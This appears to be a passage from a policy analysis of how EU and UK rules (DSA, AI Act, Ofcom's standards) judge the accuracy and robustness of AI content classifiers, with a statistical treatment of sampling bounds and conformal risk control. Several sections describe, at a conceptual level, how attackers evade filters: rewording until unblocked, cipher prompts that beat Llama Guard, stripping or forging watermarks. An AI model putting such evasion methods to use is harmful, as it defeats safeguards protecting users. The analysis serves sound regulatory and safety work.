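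In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy argues that counts of removals and appeals can't show whether moderation is accurate or proportionate, and that omitting precision and recall is increasingly hard to justify. Davy doubts the basic reports will include these measures, but thinks closer scrutiny of the largest platforms and search engines may reveal them.

Outsiders also need to be able to check the numbers. Article 37 of the DSA requires independent audits of the very large services. Zornetta (2026) considers this one of the act's most significant innovations, because critics have long regarded transparency reports as public relations. An auditor could redraw the sample and relabel it to test the reported figure as well as the paperwork behind it.

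### The AI Act after the summer's changes

The EU changed the AI Act's timetable through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The dates for some duties moved, but the general application date remained 2 August 2026, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains.

The largest delay affects Article 15, which applies to high-risk systems. These systems must be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level, and their providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against inputs designed to make the model err, which covers both evasion and false-trigger attacks. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into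 regulated products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was partly meant to give companies the technical standards before the requirements take effect.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems, so it won't apply to most classifiers that label chatbot output. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes employment, education, biometrics and migration, but not content moderation as such. A classifier that detects cheating in exams would be high-risk, but a filter that blocks violent pictures on an image service usually would not.

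Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. The marking must be as effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as is technically feasible. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* reports that systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

A detector that looks for such a mark is a classifier that labels content as "made by AI", so people can attack it in both directions, by removing the mark from a generated picture or by adding one to a genuine photograph to discredit it. Text is especially hard to mark robustly because a statistical watermark consists of slight preferences among words, which a second model can erase by rewriting the text.

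The amending law also added bans that took effect on 2 December 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, they cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. Since consent isn't visible in an image, a provider that relies on an output filter would have to either block every intimate image that might show a real person or get evidence of consent elsewhere.

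#### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering the systems Anthropic and OpenAI run. It is for developers of the most capable models, which the AI Act calls models with systemic risk. The Act requires these developers to carry out and document adversarial testing. The code is a voluntary way to show that they comply.

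Developers that sign the chapter commit to mitigations that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking or attempts to retrain the model. The mitigations it lists include filtering a model's inputs and outputs. The code doesn't set a maximum success rate for attacks or a minimum number of hours that a filter must withstand them. The developer, and then the Commission's AI Office, would judge whether a result like UK AISI's quick jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 means that safeguards aren't "sufficiently robust".

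### Ofcom's criteria under the Online Safety Act

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, has two sets of rules for automated detection. One determines which tools Ofcom could force a service to use, and the other recommends measures for services to take themselves.

#### Accrediting a detection tool

Ofcom can order a service to use accredited technology against terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse. It can't use this power until the government has approved minimum standards of accuracy and some tools have met them. Ofcom has sent the government a draft, *Minimum Standards of Accuracy in the Detection of Terrorism and CSEA Content* (2026), which scores the evidence for a tool's accuracy but sets no limit on the tool's errors.

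An assessor asks the developer a series of questions and gives each answer 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, and 0 otherwise. The points for each objective become a score out of 100. A tool needs at least 80 for performance metrics and at least 40 for every other objective. It also needs at least 60 for each of four broader principles (technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability) and at least 60 overall.

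Ofcom's *Technical information relating to minimum standards of accuracy proposals* (2026) gives sample questions that show how demanding the scores are. Five questions cover performance metrics and are worth 25 points in total. A score of 80 requires 20 points, so the developer needs full marks on at least four. Full marks on the first question require independent verification and large, representative tests. The false-alarm rate is a mandatory metric, but a high rate doesn't by itself fail a tool if the developer can show that the results make it suitable for its intended use.

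Resistance to attack counts for less. The objective on threats has three sample questions, worth 15 points in total, and a tool needs only 6 to meet it. A tool could get there with 5 for its work on reducing errors, 1 for adapting to new kinds of manipulation, and 0 for its results in simulated attacks. It would still have to do well on the other robustness objectives, such as secure development and reliable operation, to reach 60 for the principle. Ofcom may change the questions, but under this sample it could accredit a tool with no useful evidence from simulated attacks.

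#### What services should do themselves

Ofcom's codes of practice recommend measures to online services, which can follow them or meet their legal duties in another way. In June 2025, Ofcom proposed that some larger services assess whether suitable tools exist for detecting fraud, grooming, suicide content and abuse images, and use any that do. Under the draft criteria, a tool should strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall", and people should review an appropriate proportion of what it detects.

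The draft listed factors for a service to consider, including how common the harmful content is, the share of detections that are false alarms, and how well later checks catch them. For abuse images and grooming, services should also consider the importance of avoiding false reports to the National Crime Agency.

According to Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026), updated on 16 November, the regulator then decided that certain services should use technology that can detect previously unidentified abuse images. It also decided that services should ban users who generate, share or upload child abuse content. Next spring, Ofcom will consult on detection technology for a broader range of harms. CNA's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material* reports that Ofcom expects the new duties to take effect from early 2027, if Parliament approves.

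Known images are easier to detect because software can compare an upload with a database of digital fingerprints. Detecting a new image requires a classifier, which can make all the errors described in earlier sections. Together, the two recommendations also make false alarms more harmful. If a service bans people based on a label, an attacker who can get the classifier to label a holiday photograph as abuse material can get an innocent person banned, and perhaps reported to the police.

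### What a random sample can prove

Suppose a classifier misses a share m of harmful outputs. If an operator draws n of them at random, the chance that the classifier flags them all is

(1 − m)ⁿ.

For m = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. If the true miss rate were 0.1% or more, a test would therefore have no misses at most 5% of the time, which is why the earlier example of 3,000 toxic texts gives 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the miss rate is 3/n when there are no misses. A single miss among the 3,000 would raise that limit to about 0.16%.

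The same formula works for false alarms, and harmless outputs to test are easy to find. To show that the false alarm rate is below the 0.05% that Anthropic measured on its traffic, an operator would need to test about 6,000 random harmless outputs without a false alarm.

A random sample of harmful outputs is much harder to get. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the operator would have to label about 300 million exchanges to find 3,000 harmful ones. Collecting them from the classifier's own flags would be easier but useless for this purpose, because that sample leaves out every harmful output the classifier missed.

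Checking the outputs that the classifier let through doesn't solve the problem either. If a sample of 3,000 contains no harmful outputs, operators can say with 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of all passed outputs are harmful. In 100 million exchanges, that still allows for almost 100,000 harmful outputs getting through, when only about 1,000 exist, so operators can't tell whether the classifier catches all of them or none. For rare attributes, they therefore tend to test on human-written or machine-generated examples, and the guarantee then covers outputs like those examples instead of real traffic.

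### Choosing a threshold with conformal risk control

The bound above tests a threshold that the operator has already chosen. Conformal risk control uses the sample to choose one that keeps the expected error below a target α.

Let λ = 1 − t, where t is the threshold, so a larger λ means more flags. For each harmful output i in the sample, the loss Lᵢ(λ) is 1 if the classifier misses the output and 0 if it flags it. Raising λ can remove misses but never add any. The operator chooses the smallest λ for which

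(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 allows for the worst case, in which the classifier misses the next output. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the chosen value, λ̂, then satisfies

E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α,

where Lₙ₊₁ is the loss on the next harmful output. With 3,000 samples and a target of 0.1%, the operator can raise the threshold until the classifier misses two of them, since 3/3,001 is just under 0.1%. A third miss would be too many.

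*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this guarantee holds only on average, over both the random sample and the next output. An unlucky sample can therefore produce a threshold that is too high. In this example, if no two outputs have the same score, the true miss rate would exceed 0.1% about 42% of the time. A regulator who wants confidence in the particular threshold a company uses should ask for a bound like the one in the previous section.

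The method also puts no limit on false alarms when the sample contains only harmful outputs.

### The step that fails under attack

The proof of conformal risk control pools the 3,000 sampled outputs with the next one and takes the smallest λ that keeps the share of misses in the pool at or below α, which here means at most three misses among 3,001 outputs. The operator chose λ̂ by counting the next output as a miss, so λ̂ is at least as large as this λ and can't produce more misses.

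The next assumption is exchangeability, which means that the order of the outputs carries no information. The next output is then equally likely to be any member of the pool, so its chance of being one of the three misses is at most 3/3,001.

An attacker who keeps rewording a request until the system stops blocking it has selected an output that the classifier misses. The loss on that output is 1, whatever the average loss in the pool. The algebra is still correct, but it applies to outputs drawn at random from the pool.

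The simpler bound fails at the same point because the formula (1 − m)ⁿ assumes a fixed m for the source of the sample, and an attacker can switch to a different source. In Bassani and Sanchez's tests, Llama Guard 3 8B missed 1% of plainly worded unsafe prompts and 100% of the same prompts in cipher. Testing more plain prompts would have made the 1% estimate more precise but would not have revealed the failure on prompts in cipher.

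*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that the assumption may not hold in practice, and gives more weight to samples that resemble the new input. This can help when users' habits change gradually. But the guarantee loosens as new inputs differ more from the sample, and an attacker can make them differ as much as necessary. A company could also sample real attacks from its logs, but the resulting rate would hold only until attackers changed their methods, and the logs may omit attacks that succeeded unnoticed.

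### Which legal demands the evidence can meet

The rules require several different kinds of evidence, and statistics can provide only some of them.

| Legal demand | Suitable evidence | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and error rate on ordinary traffic (DSA, Article 15) | Random samples with reliable human labels, counting misses and false alarms separately | The miss rate for very rare attributes, unless the sample is enormous |
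| Reasons and human review (DSA, Articles 17 and 20) | Records of decisions and of who handled complaints | Whether people who never complained got correct decisions |
| Robustness against attack (AI Act, code of practice, Ofcom) | Tests by adaptive attackers, with their access, time and budget stated | Resistance to attacks that nobody tried |
| Robust marking (AI Act, Article 50) | Tests after compression, cropping, translation and rewriting, plus attempts to forge the mark | Survival of every edit that leaves the content useful |
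| No intimate images without consent (AI Act, Article 5) | A check of consent outside the image | Consent, from the image alone |

Companies can meet the first demand now, at least for common attributes such as spam. Most of the cost is human labelling, and a platform that publishes only its overturn rate could do better with a modest budget. To test robustness, a company needs testers who can see the system's responses and change their approach, as in Anthropic's bounties and UK AISI's tests. A random sample of any size is the wrong evidence for this. Certified radii can add a guarantee against small changes, but an attacker can make large ones.

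No current method can guarantee that a classifier will catch every harmful output an attacker might produce. No company could comply if Article 50 required a mark that always survives, or if the code required a filter that nobody can break. Qualifications such as "appropriate", "sufficiently" and "as far as technically feasible" make the rules possible to follow, but a company can't know in advance whether it has done enough.

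### Flexible wording or numerical limits

In *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to our December 2024 Technology Notices Consultation* (2026), Ofcom argues for flexibility on three grounds. One accuracy limit wouldn't suit both terrorism content and child abuse images, because terrorism content often needs judgement about context. When Ofcom accredits a tool, it doesn't yet know which service might use it. And even if Ofcom required every developer to test on the same dataset, it couldn't easily tell whether they had run the tests honestly or had processed the data to improve their results.

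The National Crime Agency wanted test sets with an explicit ratio of illegal to harmless content. Ofcom replied that real services carry mostly harmless content. Precision depends on how much of the content is illegal, so a tool could meet a precision threshold in the laboratory and miss it in use. A tool with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would have about 99% precision on a test set that is half illegal, but only about 0.1% on a service where one item in 100,000 is illegal.

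Ofcom consulted on a numerical alternative. Its *Annexes 11-14* list metrics for which it would have used independent tests to calculate benchmark thresholds. It rejected mandatory independent testing in May, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). Independent testing would have addressed Ofcom's worry about dishonest developers, since the tester would run the tool. But the tester would still have to find test data that resemble a service nobody has chosen yet.

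The main argument for numerical limits on errors is that they protect users' rights. In the Society for Computers and Law's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), Graham Smith, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, argues that a rule restricting speech must let people foresee its effects with reasonable certainty. Under Ofcom's 2025 draft, each service would decide how many false alarms are acceptable and how much human review is appropriate. Similar services could reach completely different answers, and Ofcom accepted that the effect on free expression could vary significantly between services. Smith doubts that a court could judge whether the interference with speech was proportionate without a figure for how much lawful speech the tools may block.

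Smith's argument is strong for false alarms, because a service can measure them on ordinary traffic and keep them below a limit. It is weaker for attacks, because a maximum success rate for jailbreaks would mean little unless the rule also specified who attacks, what they can see and how long they have. Otherwise, a developer could meet the limit by hiring unskilled attackers. Any such limit would also become outdated quickly as automated red-teaming improves.

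Regulators could specify how companies measure errors without setting one limit for every service. They could require a random sample of stated size, separate rates for misses and false alarms, a margin of error, and a breakdown by attribute and language. For tests of deliberate attacks, they could require companies to report what access the testers had and how many hours they spent, along with the result. This would keep most of the flexibility Ofcom wants and make the published figures comparable. A numerical limit would be easiest to justify for false alarms that lead to bans or police reports, because these harm innocent people most and their rate can be measured.

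Ofcom is becoming more prescriptive about which tools services use, but not about error rates. The Society for Computers and Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* reports that Ofcom is considering directing certain services to use specific technologies it considers effective, instead of letting each service decide what is suitable. That would make the rules more predictable for companies, but users would still need to know how often the chosen tools are wrong.
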